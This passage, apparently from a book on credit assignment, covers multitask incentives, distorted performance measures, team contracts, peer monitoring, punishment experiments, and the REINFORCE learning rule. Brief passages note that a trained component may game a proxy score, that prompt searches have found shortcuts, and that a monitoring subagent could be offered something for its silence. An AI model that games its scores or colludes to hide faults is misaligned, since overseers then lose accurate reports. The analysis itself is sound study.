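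The proof uses two imaginary worlds that produce identical records. Suppose a program can look up a fact in a main database or a backup. It uses the main database when a setting is 1 and the backup when it is 0, and the lookup always succeeds. The setting is equally likely to be 1 or 0 and never appears in the text. The table shows whether a lookup in each database would succeed (1) or fail (0).

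| | Setting 1, main (used) | Setting 1, backup (not used) | Setting 0, main (not used) | Setting 0, backup (used) | Average effect of main instead of backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | +½ |
| World 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −½ |

In world 1, the main database always works and the backup works half the time. In world 2, the reverse is true. The two worlds differ only in cases that never occur, so both produce the same records, in which each database handles half the lookups and every lookup succeeds. An engineer using these records to decide which database to shut down would be guessing, and a wrong guess would make half the lookups fail. More data of this kind would not help, nor would a better statistical method.

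A simple experiment would reveal the average effect of the choice of database, even if the setting stayed hidden. If the engineer chose by tossing a coin, regardless of the setting, one database would soon start failing about half the time. Restoring the state and trying the other database would also show how the effect differs between settings.

Many methods use neither real reruns nor logged comparisons with defensible assumptions. Some use a language model to estimate how events would have gone if a participant had acted differently. Zhang ranks these estimates below both because they depend on the model that produces them. They may still be useful for training.

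Even a rerun may not restore the state as well as it seems to. Researchers often stop a language model partway through an answer, feed the text so far back in as a new prompt, and assume that this restores the model's earlier state. Matteson (2026), in *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, tested this assumption with three small models on school mathematics problems. At points where a model had been nearly undecided between two tokens (words or pieces of words), he compared how often each choice led to a correct answer. In the main test, repeating the comparison from the model's saved internal state changed the sign of the estimated credit in 15.1 percent of cases, counting changes to or from zero. Feeding the text back in changed it in 33.8 percent. Only 3.9 percent were outright reversals between helpful and harmful.

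The disagreements came from rounding. Computers add the same numbers in a different order depending on how they group the work, which changes the results slightly. When Matteson switched to software that fixes the order, all the disagreements vanished. This problem is much milder than the one with the two databases, because the errors roughly cancel out over many estimates. They still matter for picking out the few most important tokens, since feeding the text back in led to a noticeably different selection.

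Programs that act on the outside world are harder to rerun. Restoring a model's internal state does not bring back a web page that has since changed or unsend an email, so the experimenter would also need a copy of the environment.

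## When only some contributions can be measured

Experiments and reruns may show what one of a member's activities adds but not what another adds. A school can count how many pupils pass a test of basic skills, but it has no comparable measure of how much curiosity a teacher has aroused. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked how an employer should pay someone whose work can be only partly measured. They wanted to explain why firms so often pay fixed wages even when they have good measures of output and workers respond strongly to bonuses. They argued that a bonus makes people work harder but also shifts their attention toward whatever earns it and away from everything else.

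### One worker, two tasks

Suppose a worker puts effort a into a task that his employer can measure exactly and effort b into a task that the employer can't measure. Output is 2√(ab), but the employer can't measure it in time to base pay on it. The worker's cost is ½(a + b − 1)², which depends only on his total effort and is lowest at one unit. He would rather do one unit of work than none, but he dislikes doing more than that.

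With flat pay, he supplies one unit in total. Every way of dividing it costs him the same, so he is willing to split it as his employer asks. If he puts half into each task, output is 2√(½ × ½) = 1. His cost is zero, so surplus is also 1.

If the employer now adds a bonus of β for each unit of a, the worker moves all his effort from b to a, because this earns him money without extra effort. He then raises a until its marginal cost, a − 1, equals β. With a bonus of ½, he works 50 percent harder than before, at a cost of 0.125, and output is 2√(1.5 × 0) = 0. Even a tiny bonus reduces output to 0. A target for a does no better than flat pay. If the employer requires a to be ½, the worker also sets b to ½, as he would have done without the target. If the employer requires a to be 1, he sets b to 0.

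Flat pay is not fully efficient. Surplus is highest, at 1.5, when the worker puts one unit of effort into each task, for an output of 2. To get this, the employer must pay the same rate for both tasks, since the worker would abandon whichever paid less. If the only measure of b is noisy and the worker dislikes risk, the best rate for both is 1/(1 + rσ²), where r is his risk aversion and σ² is the variance of the measurement error. When rσ² is 4, the rate is 0.2 and surplus is 1.1. As the measure of b gets noisier, the rate for a also falls toward zero, even though the employer can measure a perfectly.

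Holmström and Milgrom use the same reasoning to explain why home renovation contracts seldom reward finishing on time, though delays are common and disruptive. A contractor in a hurry might neglect details that the homeowner can't specify in advance. Commercial construction contracts often do reward it, and commercial buyers are better able to set and check quality standards.

### When a bonus helps

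The result depends on the two tasks competing for the same effort. Suppose instead that each has its own cost, ½(a − ½)² and ½(b − ½)². Flat pay again leads to an effort of ½ on each task and an output of 1. A bonus of ½ on a raises a to 1 and leaves b unchanged, so output rises to 1.41 and surplus to 1.29. If doing one task makes the other easier, the case for a bonus is stronger.

The unmeasured task also has to matter enough for flat pay to beat a bonus. If output were a + b, a bonus of 1 on a would produce two units of a and the maximum surplus of 1.5, even with no effort on b. Holmström and Milgrom assume that the job is worthless if the unmeasured task gets no attention, but a weaker assumption is enough. If output is a + 2b, flat pay with all effort on b gives a surplus of 2, while the best bonus on a gives only 1.5.

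Flat pay works only because the worker supplies one unit of effort without a bonus. If his cost of effort were ½(a + b)², he would supply no effort under flat pay and only a under a bonus, so output would be zero in both cases. The employer would then need some measure of b, however poor, or of output.

A share in the output changes the result as well. Suppose output is visible and the worker receives half of it, as he would in a team of two. Without a bonus, he supplies 1.5 units of effort, divides them evenly, and produces a surplus of 1.375. A bonus of 0.15 on a shifts his effort slightly toward a but also makes him work harder, and surplus rises to 1.395. A bonus of 0.5 shifts his effort too far, and surplus falls to 1.29. A team that shares its output can therefore benefit from modest rewards for what it can measure. Holmström and Milgrom warn against strong rewards for individual projects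 where people also do team work that is hard to trace to them.

### Dividing the tasks between people

An employer can also avoid the conflict by giving the tasks to different people. Holmström and Milgrom find that he should give one worker the tasks that are easiest to measure and another the rest, even if the two are equally able. Two workers like the one above, both on flat pay, supply one unit each and produce 2. If one does only a and earns a bonus of ½, he supplies 1.5 units while his colleague supplies one unit of b. Output rises to 2.45 and surplus to 2.32. The tasks can't be split this way when they are aspects of a single job, such as working fast and working carefully on the same piece.

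Their evidence comes from how firms organize work. In the electronic components industry, many firms employed their own salespeople in some districts and used independent representatives in others. Anderson and Schmittlein found that the best predictor of an in-house sales force was the difficulty of measuring each person's sales. In fast food, franchisees paid at most 10 percent of their sales in royalties and kept the rest, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive based on sales or profit. A franchisee also owns the future value of his restaurant, so he has a reason not to ruin it to raise this month's sales. These patterns fit the theory, but the firms chose these arrangements themselves, so other differences between the districts or restaurants could explain the patterns.

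### Precise measures of the wrong thing

In the worked example, the measure of a is accurate but incomplete. The economist George Baker studied measures that a worker can raise by doing things of no value. Holmström gives a simple version in which the employer values only effort e₁, but the measure is e₁ + e₂, where e₂ is manipulation.

Suppose the two efforts cost ½e₁² and ½e₂². A bonus of α leads the worker to choose α of each, so surplus is α − α². The best bonus is ½, which yields a surplus of ¼ out of a possible ½. Now suppose the measure is instead e₁ plus a large random error. If the worker doesn't mind risk, a bonus of 1 leads him to supply one unit of e₁ and no manipulation, for the full surplus of ½. For such a worker, the measure's usefulness depends on whether it rises and falls with value when he changes what he does.

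Suppose the two efforts produce value p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ and the measure is g₁e₁ + g₂e₂. With these costs, the best bonus achieves a fraction cos²θ of the possible surplus, where θ is the angle between the vectors (p₁, p₂) and (g₁, g₂), and the rest is lost. In the manipulation example, θ is 45 degrees, so half the possible surplus is lost.

Holmström describes two cases of people manipulating measures on a large scale. In Atlanta's public schools, where the authorities used test results to judge teachers, an investigation of the 2009 tests found cheating at 44 of 56 schools and concluded that 178 teachers and principals had corrected pupils' answers. At Wells Fargo, managers under pressure to meet sales targets opened accounts without their customers' knowledge. The accounts earned the bank about $2.6 million, and it paid $185 million in penalties. Neither case has a comparison group without the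 incentives, so we can't tell from them how much of the cheating the incentives caused.

Employers appear to take these dangers into account. *Performance Measure Properties and Incentives* (2004) examines the contracts of auto dealership managers, using two indicators of how risky a performance measure is, two of how much it distorts effort, and one of how easily a manager could manipulate it. The study finds that these properties have important effects on contract design.

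### When another measure is worth having

In *Moral hazard and observability* (1979), Holmström showed that an employer who already bases pay on a result x should also use a second measure y whenever y carries information about effort that x does not. Let f(x, y; a) be the probability of seeing x and y when effort is a. Then y is useless if f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) × h(x; a), because x contains everything the two measures together reveal about effort.

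Burglary insurance illustrates this. If locking the door affects only the chance of a break-in, a break-in is weak evidence that the householder was careless, but the value of the stolen goods adds nothing to that evidence. The householder should therefore pay the same deductible whether he loses a bicycle or a painting.

A measure can also help by showing how much luck affected a result. In one of Holmström's examples, a repairman's pay depends on how long a machine runs. He should be paid more if the machine stops because of a component he doesn't look after than if it stops after the same time because of one he does. A colleague's results are useful in the same way if the same luck affected both workers.

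Even a very noisy measure is worth using if it contains some new information. When pay depends on it only slightly, the improvement in incentives outweighs the extra risk. This assumes that the measure costs nothing to collect, that the worker dislikes risk, and that the employer can use any form of contract. It also relies on the technical assumption that if small changes in effort don't benefit the worker, larger ones don't either. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* (2018) gives a condition that doesn't need this last assumption.

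The principle applies to a worker with one kind of effort. In the two-task example, the employer can measure a perfectly but gains nothing from doing so.

### When the designer does not know what members can do

The informativeness principle suggests that teams should use detailed measures of individual performance whenever they can get them, but many partnerships just split the profits. The reason Dai and Toikka (2022) offer in *Robust Incentives for Teams* is that the contract's designer may not know everything the members could do.

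In this model, the members know all the available actions, but the designer knows only some of them. The designer judges each contract by its worst performance across all possible sets of additional actions. Nobody minds risk, pay can't be negative, and if there are several equilibria, the members play the one that best serves the designer's goal.

A contest does very badly by this standard. In a 2017 draft of Dai and Toikka's paper, two workers compete for a bonus that goes to whoever produces more, and each turns out to have an extra action that takes him no effort, such as stealing credit or sabotaging his rival. A worker who uses it wins if his rival is working normally, but if both use it, they produce nothing and split the bonus. If both work normally, at least one of them expects no more than half of the bonus, so he switches and collects all of it. His rival then has to switch too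 to get half. In the only equilibrium, both use the action and output is zero.

Dai and Toikka prove that the same thing can happen under almost any contract that lets one member gain when another loses. The contracts that avoid it make everyone's pay rise and fall together in fixed proportions. If the members' pay must also add up to exactly the output, each member has to get a fixed percentage of it. Such a profit share therefore gives the best guarantee, even if the team has detailed measures of each member's work. Linear pay also gives the best profit guarantee to an outside owner who keeps what is left after the members are paid.

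In Version A, where output is a₁ + a₂, this safety means giving up some surplus when the members can only choose how hard to work. In that case, the winner-takes-all contest described earlier gives the full surplus of 1, and an equal split gives 0.75. If the members might have other options, the contest guarantees nothing, while an equal split guarantees at least 0.5. Surplus can fall nearly that far if, for example, each member can either supply an effort of ½ or take an effortless shortcut, and output is 1 if neither takes the shortcut, 0.76 if one does, and 0.52 if both do. Under an equal split, a member whose partner works gets 0.38 from the shortcut and 0.375 from working. If his partner takes the shortcut, he gets 0.26 from taking it too and 0.255 from working. Both therefore take it, and surplus is 0.52.

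Members can still free ride, so for some worthwhile projects no profit share can guarantee a positive surplus. If a project costs each of its n members c, and doing nothing is free, a profit share can guarantee a positive surplus only if output exceeds n²c. For example, a two-member project that costs each member 1 and produces 3 has a surplus of 1, but it would have to produce more than 4 to meet this condition.

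The case for profit sharing therefore depends on how little the designer knows. If he can rule out most imaginable shortcuts, individual measures become more attractive. Other models of uncertainty lead to different conclusions. Kambhampati (2024), in *Robust performance evaluation of independent agents*, finds that a designer who doesn't know all the possible actions should link workers' pay even if their work is unrelated, which is nearly the opposite of the informativeness principle. Camboni and Porcellacchia (2022), in *Monitoring Team Members*, consider a firm whose workers are unsure whether their colleagues will work. A team bonus would make each worker's pay depend on those colleagues, so the firm typically pays some workers on individual performance alone.

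### Scoring a component on a by-product

An engineer training one component of a larger program may also find that a by-product is easier to count than the result he wants. Suppose the component divides one unit of computing time between fetching documents, a, and checking them, b, and the quality of the final answer is 2√(ab). Quality is highest, at 1, when the time is split equally. If the engineer trains the component on the number of documents it fetches, training will push it toward spending all its time on fetching, and quality will fall to zero.

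This can happen even if the component has no preferences, and so no dislike of effort. The tasks compete for limited computing time, and the score rewards the wrong use of it, much as the bucket brigade's payments rewarded parasitic rules. This is Baker's problem without moral hazard.

Flat pay is harder to apply to an agent's components. A worker on a fixed wage still does his base level of work, but an untrained component that receives no score has nothing to learn from. If the component already follows instructions, as a prompted language model does, the engineer can simply ask it to check its documents. Otherwise, the engineer can train it on the final answer and, if that feedback is too sparse or noisy, add the document count with a small weight w.

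If training finds the division of time that maximizes 2√(ab) + wa, the quality of the answer is 2/√(4 + w²). A weight of 0.2 lowers quality by half a percent, a weight of 1 by 11 percent, and a weight of 5 by 63 percent. A small weight may be worthwhile if it speeds up learning, and designers make a similar trade when they add training losses that even out the work among a network's experts. But the formula holds only if the component can do nothing except fetch and check. If it could also raise the count by fetching the same document repeatedly, even a small weight might encourage that, and automatic searches for better prompts have found shortcuts too. The engineer can guard against the shortcuts he thinks of, for example by counting only distinct documents, but to catch the rest he has to keep comparing the score with the quality of the final answers.

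## Peer monitoring and mutual sanctions

Coworkers may easily see work that an employer cannot measure cheaply. Varian (1989), in *Monitoring Agents with Other Agents*, points out that economists often treat effort as unobservable when it is merely expensive for the employer to observe. His example is village moneylenders in Bangladesh, who might charge 150 percent interest a year when world rates were 10 to 20 percent. Outside lenders did not undercut them, partly because the loans were so small that checking on borrowers could easily cost more than the profit. A local moneylender already knew his clients' reputations and could see what they did with the money.

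Members of a team can often judge each other's work more easily than a supervisor can. A lawyer can see how well a colleague on the same case has prepared, and when two men lift a crate, each can feel the other ease off.

Holmström's theorem assumes that pay depends only on output, but colleagues who know which member shirked can punish that person. Miller showed that fines still don't work in a team of two that divides all its output, because the accuser would collect the fine and so could gain from a false accusation. Snubbing a partner avoids this problem because it hurts him without paying anyone.

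### Peer pressure in the two-member team

Kandel and Lazear's *Peer Pressure and Partnerships* (1992) adds a term for peer pressure to the usual model of a team. If n partners share output x equally, member i's payoff is x/n − v(aᵢ) − P(aᵢ), where aᵢ is his effort, v is the cost of that effort to him, and P is the discomfort or loss that his colleagues' disapproval causes him. P can also depend on his colleagues' own efforts and on what they do to enforce a standard. If P falls as his effort rises, he has a reason to work harder than his share of output alone would justify.

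In version A, where output is a₁ + a₂, suppose that each member suffers k for every unit by which his effort falls short of 1. Up to an effort of 1, member 1's payoff is

(a₁ + a₂)/2 − a₁²/2 − k(1 − a₁).

Extra effort earns him pay at a rate of ½, reduces the pressure on him at a rate of k, and has a marginal cost of a₁, so he chooses an effort of ½ + k. When k is ½, both members supply 1 and surplus reaches its maximum of 1. Neither faces any pressure, because neither falls short. In version B, where output is 2√(a₁a₂), the same k has the same effect. It also rules out the equilibrium in which both members do nothing, because a member with an idle partner still gains by working, which spares him some of the pressure. In a team of n members, k has to be 1 − 1/n, which is 0.9 for a team of ten.

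Weaker pressure raises the surplus by less than the rise in effort suggests. If k is ¼, both members supply 0.75, and output minus the cost of effort is about 0.94. But each suffers for falling short by 0.25, which reduces the surplus to about 0.81, only slightly above the 0.75 they would get without pressure. An excessive standard can leave them worse off than no standard. If k is ½ and the members expect 1.5 units from each other, both still supply 1, but each suffers 0.25 for falling short, and the surplus is only 0.5.

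Varian concludes that an employer gains more from a colleague who helps a worker than from one who threatens him, if each changes the worker's costs by the same amount. Help that makes the desired action a dollar cheaper and a threat that makes the alternative a dollar more expensive both leave the worker more inclined to do what the employer wants. But only the help also makes the job more attractive, so the employer can pay him less without losing him.

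### Guilt, shame and material sanctions

Kandel and Lazear distinguish guilt from shame. A member can feel guilty about letting his colleagues down even if they can never find out. He needs to know only his own effort and the standard he missed, so guilt can work in a team that can observe only its total output. Holmström's theorem doesn't apply because guilt changes the cost of slacking. With k at ½, a member of version A who cuts his effort slightly below 1 saves effort worth almost as much as the lost output, but guilt offsets half of that saving. Together, the two members' net savings are no more than the drop in output, so an equal split is enough to deter them both. Border's proof excludes this case because it assumes smooth costs, and the cost of effort here has a corner at 1.

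Shame requires other people to see what a member did, and he has to know that they can. They don't have to do anything about it. A material sanction, such as a fine or exclusion from the group, also requires them to have something to take away from him and be willing to take it.

*Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 2000) cites Hywel Francis's description of peer sanctions during the British miners' strike of 1984. Mining communities expelled strikebreakers from football teams, bands and choirs, and made them sing on their own in chapel. The strikebreakers were punished for going to work, so peer pressure enforces whatever standard the peers hold, which is not necessarily the effort an employer would like.

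### Cashiers who can see each other

*Peers at Work* (Mas and Moretti, 2006) separates the effect of being watched from the effect of watching. It studies cashiers at a national supermarket chain. Their pay depended little on their individual speed, and because customers can move to a shorter line, a slow cashier leaves more work for the others. Over two years, scanners recorded how many items each cashier processed per second. Mas and Moretti estimated each cashier's usual speed, then used ten-minute intervals to examine how cashiers responded when faster or slower colleagues came on and off shift.

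A cashier worked 1.7 percent faster when the average usual speed of his colleagues was 10 percent higher. The chain set its schedules two weeks ahead, and the mix of colleagues who would be working ten minutes later had no effect on a cashier's current speed, which suggests that the result was not due to fast colleagues arriving at busy times. Mas and Moretti also note that a laboratory experiment by Falk and Ichino produced a similar figure of 1.4 percent.

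The layout of the registers helps explain the effect. Mas and Moretti found that cashiers sped up when a fast colleague could see them, but not when they could see her and she could not see them. This suggests that they were responding to being watched, rather than to guilt or her enthusiasm. They also responded more to colleagues whose shifts often overlapped with their own. When any new cashier arrived, fast or slow, the cashiers she could see sped up and the others slowed down. Those who slowed down seem to have let her take some of their work, as the theory of free riding predicts.

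These results are good evidence for shame or fear of sanctions over guilt, though they don't distinguish shame from fear of sanctions. The effect was modest and came mostly from slow cashiers working faster near fast ones. Mas and Moretti calculated that the best mix of fast and slow cashiers would raise productivity by 0.2 percent, saving the chain 124,000 hours of work and more than $2.5 million a year. The chain might have to spend some or all of these savings on higher wages, because cashiers valued choosing their own shifts.

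### Who does the punishing?

A glance may be enough to shame a colleague, but confronting him takes time and may end a friendship. The member who confronts him gives up the time and risks the friendship, while everyone who shares the output benefits. Economists call the temptation to leave punishment to others second-order free riding.

The problem depends on team size. Suppose version A has ten members who split output equally, and one of them supplies only 0.1 units of effort. A colleague can get him to supply 1 in the next period by confronting him, which costs the colleague 0.2. Output then rises by 0.9, and surplus rises by about 0.2 after subtracting the costs of the shirker's extra effort and the confrontation. But the colleague's share of the extra output is only 0.09, less than the confrontation costs him, so he doesn't confront the shirker.

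In a team of two, there can be too much punishment instead. If one member supplies ½ and his partner can get him to supply 1 at the same cost of 0.2, output will rise by 0.5 and the partner will receive half of the increase, or 0.25. He therefore gains by confronting the shirker. However, the shirker's extra effort costs 0.375, so the pair's surplus falls by 0.075 after both costs are counted. The partner ignores most of the cost of the extra effort because he doesn't bear it.

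Both examples rely on the shirker working harder later. Punishment can't raise output that the team has already produced, so if the members will never meet again, a self-interested member won't give up anything to punish a shirker, and a shirker who knows this won't be deterred. If the team stays together, its members can also punish anyone who fails to punish. This is a form of the trigger strategies described earlier, except that the penalty can fall on one person instead of the whole team, and it has the same weakness when everyone knows which period will be the last.

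An outsider can pay for reports, as the authorities do when they offer rewards for turning in criminals. The informer then keeps the whole benefit of informing, but he also has a reason to invent offenses. Rahman's secret tests of the monitor address this problem, but an outsider must run them and pay the reward.

### Paying to punish strangers

Fehr and Gächter tested whether people would pay to punish free riders when they had nothing to gain from it. At the University of Zurich, 112 students played in groups of four. In each period, every student received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common project. Each contributed token paid 0.4 tokens to every member of the group, so the contributor lost 0.6 tokens while the group as a whole received 1.6. The students played ten periods like this and ten in which they could also see one another's contributions and assign punishment points.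 Each point cut the recipient's earnings for that period by 10 percent. The first two points a student gave to someone cost 1 token each, and further points cost more, up to a total of 30 tokens for ten points.

If everyone contributed 20 tokens, each student earned 32. A free rider among three full contributors earned 44, but if each of the others spent one token to punish him, he kept only 30.8. Three tokens of punishment therefore made free riding unprofitable. But if all the players were self-interested, none would ever punish, because everyone knew which period would be the last, and so none would contribute either.

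Some groups stayed together for all ten periods, while the experimenters reshuffled others after every period. The table gives the average contribution out of 20 tokens.

| | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Reshuffled groups, all periods | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| Reshuffled groups, final period | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Fixed groups, all periods | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Fixed groups, final period | 3.2 | 18.2 |

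In the final period with punishment, 82.5 percent of the students in fixed groups contributed everything they had, while 53 percent of the same students contributed nothing in the final period without it. The reshuffled groups are the better test of second-order free riding, because the future benefits of punishment went mostly to other people. A punisher still had a 3 in 23 chance of meeting the same free rider in the next period, but Fehr and Gächter got similar results in further sessions where no two students met twice.

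Fehr and Gächter attribute the punishment to anger. In a longer version of the paper (1999), they report that free riding caused strong negative emotions among the students who contributed, and that these emotions were stronger the further the free rider's contribution fell below the group's standard. If people get angry enough to punish at a loss, second-order free riding is less of a threat than the theory suggests. But the result depends on punishment being cheap and effective, and on students seeing exactly what everyone had contributed.

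Punishment was also wasteful, since nobody received the tokens it destroyed. A student in a fixed group who contributed at least 14 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 punishment points on average, which removed about two-thirds of his earnings. Fixed groups earned less with punishment than without it in the first three periods, and reshuffled groups earned less in eight of the ten periods. By the last period, earnings with punishment were about 20 percent higher in fixed groups and 10 percent higher in reshuffled ones. Students needed to punish less only after they had punished often enough to make the threat credible, so a team that broke up after three periods would have earned more without punishment.

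Students who contributed more than average sometimes received punishment points too, and questionnaire answers suggest that one reason was revenge by free riders. The computer shuffled the order in which it displayed contributions, so a student who wanted revenge for the previous period could not tell who was responsible.

### Making each member a stakeholder

An organization that can't rely on anger can give each member more to lose from a colleague's failure. Varian describes how the Grameen Bank, which Muhammad Yunus founded to lend to the poor in Bangladesh, did this through joint liability. Borrowers formed groups of about five. At first only two members could apply for a loan, and the others could apply later if those two repaid. If one member defaulted, the whole group could lose access to credit.

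In a ten-member team that splits its output equally, a member who stops a colleague from slacking gets only a tenth of the output he saves. Under a version of the group penalty, each member instead receives a bonus of 1 only if the whole team succeeds. If a colleague's slacking would make the team fail, a member who stops it saves his own full bonus. Confronting the colleague is then worthwhile even if it costs him 0.2, although he would still prefer that another member do it.

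Grameen recovered 98 percent of its loans, while conventional lenders in Bangladesh recovered about 30 to 40 percent. This gap doesn't show how much joint liability contributed, because Grameen's borrowers also chose their own groups, advised one another and helped with payments in hard times. The bank later moved away from joint liability.

Varian's model of how groups form shows that good borrowers may accept a bribe to admit a bad one. Suppose a good borrower can turn a loan of 1 into 1.5, while a bad borrower produces nothing. The bank interviews one randomly chosen member of each group and lends to everyone if that member is good. A bad borrower asks to join four good ones and offers each of them a quarter of his loan. If they refuse, each earns 0.5. If they admit him, the bank has a four in five chance of interviewing a good member, in which case each gets 0.5 plus the bribe of 0.25.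 The expected payoff is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, so they admit him.

Lending in sequence can prevent this. If the bad borrower is equally likely to come before or after a given good one, and his default ends the lending, the good borrower has an even chance of getting only the bribe. The good borrower's expected payoff from accepting falls to 0.8 × (½ × 0.25 + ½ × 0.75) = 0.4, so he refuses. For a group of this size, sequential lending lowers the V needed to keep bad borrowers out, from 2 to about 1.33. The threshold approaches 1 as the group grows.

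### Collusion

Colleagues who monitor each other may also lie for each other. Suppose an employer pays each member of version A a wage of 1 if his partner confirms that he supplied one unit of effort. If both work and report honestly, each has a payoff of ½. If both stay idle and vouch for each other, each has a payoff of 1. An employer who also sees total output will notice that it is 0 instead of 2. But if output is 1.5 and each member blames the other, the employer still doesn't know who fell short.

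Mutual insurance can undermine incentives without anyone lying. Suppose two apple pickers have separate baskets, each keeps whatever he picks, and both dislike the risk of a bad day. If they privately agree to pool their earnings, each keeps only half of what he adds and cuts his effort to ½. Varian proves that insurance of this kind always hurts the employer, who could have offered it himself. But the employer gains if the workers insure each other against misfortunes he can't see, such as a hospital bill, because the job then exposes them to less risk overall and he can attract them with lower pay.

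Mutual monitoring can even reduce effort when workers compete. Suppose the two pickers share a fixed wage bill of 2 in proportion to what each picks. Each supplies about 0.71 units of effort when they act separately. If both cut their effort to 0.1, each still earns 1 and avoids nearly all of the cost of effort, but each is then tempted to pick more and take a larger share. They can keep the agreement more easily if they can see each other. Mas and Moretti cite a 2005 study by Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul of a real workplace, which found that workers under relative pay took account of the harm their effort did to their colleagues' pay, especially when working alongside friends, but only when they could monitor one another.

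An employer may also gain by letting workers make side contracts with each other if they can see each other's efforts, as the economist Hideshi Itoh showed in 1993. If the members of version A split output equally and can enforce promises to each other, both will promise to supply an effort of 1, since each then gets 0.5 instead of 0.375. Whether collusion is harmful therefore depends on whether the members gain by producing more or by taking more from somebody else.

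### What a component would need

To monitor its peers, a component needs access to what each of them did, not just to their joint result. This is often easier in software than in a law firm because a program can log each part's actions and computing time, but the log may be long and hard to interpret.

A sanction also has to be something the other component would prefer to avoid. A component without preferences can't feel shame or fear a fine, but a report on its mistakes can still help an engineer assign credit.

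The observer needs a reason to report what it sees. If it has no preferences, its designer can build it to report every fault, and second-order free riding doesn't arise. If it is a subagent that would rather avoid the effort of checking, the designer has to give it a stake in catching faults that outweighs both that effort and anything the other component could offer for its silence.

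## Learning units that all receive the same reward

A designer who can't tell which component deserves credit for a result can send the same reward to all of them and let each one adjust itself. This idea owes much to Harry Klopf, who proposed in 1972 that individual neurons seek their own pleasure and that intelligence could arise from many of them doing so together. In *Structural Learning In Connectionist Systems*, Barto and Anderson (1985) built small networks based on this idea and described each unit as a self-interested agent and the network as a team. Each unit was a simple formula that fired or stayed silent partly at random, and the reward made it more or less likely to repeat what it had just done.

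Their smallest network had two units. The first received a signal of 0 or 1, and the second saw only the first unit's output and chose the network's action. If the action matched the signal, both units received a reward with probability 0.9, and otherwise with probability 0.1. In all 100 runs, the network reached 98 percent of the best possible performance within 1,500 trials. In about half of the runs both units learned to copy their input, and in the rest both learned to reverse it. Copying is right for one unit only if the other copies too, so this is team production in the strict sense.

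A harder task took much longer. The network received a two-digit address and four data inputs, and had to output the data input at that address. All 30 runs succeeded, but they took an average of 133,149 trials, or about 2,080 for each of the 64 possible inputs.

### The REINFORCE rule

Barto and Anderson had no proof that such networks would improve. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, supplied part of one for a family of learning rules called REINFORCE. After each trial, every unit receives the same reward r, and the weight that unit i puts on its input xⱼ changes by

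Δwᵢⱼ = α(r − b) × ∂ ln gᵢ/∂wᵢⱼ.

Here α is a small step size, gᵢ is the probability with which the unit produced the output it did, and b is a baseline, such as the recent average reward. For a common type of unit that fires with probability pᵢ, the rule becomes

Δwᵢⱼ = α(r − b)(yᵢ − pᵢ)xⱼ,

where yᵢ is 1 if the unit fired and 0 if it did not.

Suppose a unit fires with probability 0.3, its input is 1, α is 0.1, and the reward exceeds the baseline by 2. The unit's weight rises by 0.1 × 2 × 0.7 = 0.14 if it fired and falls by 0.1 × 2 × 0.3 = 0.06 if it did not. These changes cancel on average when firing has no effect on the reward, because 0.3 × 0.14 = 0.7 × 0.06, but the weight rises on average when firing tends to raise the reward.

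Williams proved that if all units use the same α, the average change in the network's weights is α times the gradient of expected reward, which is the direction in which expected reward rises fastest. The reasoning is short:

1. Expected reward is the sum, over every possible pattern of firing, of the pattern's probability P times its reward. Since ∂P/∂w = P × ∂ ln P/∂w, the slope of expected reward is the average of r × ∂ ln P/∂w.
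2. P is the product of the units' individual probabilities, so ln P is a sum, and only unit i's own term contains its weights. The update can therefore ignore what the other units did.
3. Subtracting b makes no difference on average, because probabilities always add up to 1 and so the average of ∂ ln P/∂w is zero.

Following the gradient on average doesn't guarantee a good result. Williams warns that a network may settle where every small change makes it worse, even though a large change would improve it. A unit may also settle permanently on the worse of two actions through bad luck. Even when REINFORCE works, it is usually very slow.

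### Why this is not Holmström's problem

The members of Holmström's teams have to divide their output among themselves. A reward signal is a number, so a program can give every unit a full copy, whether there are ten units or ten million. Each unit then has a full marginal share, meaning that its own reward rises by the whole of any increase in the team's reward. The members of a human team could each have a full marginal share only if an outsider collected fees from them and covered the extra payments when output was unexpectedly high.

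Even dividing the reward among the units would do no harm. If each of n units received r/n, every update would be n times smaller, and the designer could correct for this by multiplying the learning rate α by n. An apple picker who keeps a tenth of a shared basket works less because he still bears the whole cost of his effort, whereas the REINFORCE rule has no term for the cost of effort.

Learning is difficult because every unit's reward also depends on what all the others did. Suppose n units each choose +1 or −1 by tossing a fair coin, and the reward R is the sum of their choices. Each unit should learn to choose +1. If unit i's choice is xᵢ, the product R × xᵢ estimates the effect of that choice from one trial (REINFORCE uses the same product, apart from a constant). The product equals 1 plus n − 1 terms that are each +1 or −1 at random, so its mean is 1 and its variance is n − 1.

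With 100 units, the estimate's standard deviation is about 10, while the effect it measures is 1. An estimate from a single trial has the right sign half of the time and the wrong sign 42 percent of the time. Averaging over m trials reduces the variance to 99/m, so a standard error of ½ requires about 400 trials. All the units can learn from the same 400 trials, but the number needed grows in proportion to the number of units.

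A baseline doesn't help here, because the average reward is already zero, but it matters more later in training. If the other 99 units have learned to choose +1 in 95 percent of trials, the variance of the remaining unit's estimate is nearly 8,000 without a baseline and about 19 with one. Subtracting the reward the other units would have produced without unit i would remove the noise entirely. That leaves xᵢ, and xᵢ × xᵢ is always 1, so one trial is enough.

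### A town that votes by tossing coins

*Structural Credit Assignment with Coordinated Exploration* (Chung, 2022) illustrates the same problem with an output that is not a sum. A town of 99 people elects one of two unknown candidates, John and Peter, and everyone votes by tossing a coin. If a resident votes for John but Peter wins and the economy does badly, REINFORCE makes that resident more likely to vote for Peter, because the bad outcome followed a vote for John.

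This wrong lesson cancels out over many elections, but the resident's vote changes the result only when the other 98 split evenly. The probability of that is 98!/(49! × 49!) × 0.5⁹⁸, or about 0.080 (Chung gives 0.0789). If a good mayor is worth +1 and a bad one −1, the average effect of a vote is also 0.080, and the resident needs about 615 elections to estimate it with a standard error half that size. With 9,999 voters, the probability falls to about 0.008, and the resident needs roughly 100 times as many elections.

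Now suppose the resident subtracts from the reward the average of the rewards that his two possible votes would have produced, with everyone else's vote unchanged. The result is zero when his vote made no difference, positive when it helped and negative when it hurt. About 46 elections are then enough. Unlike in the example with the sum, some noise remains, because his vote makes no difference in 92 percent of elections and he learns nothing about its effect from them.

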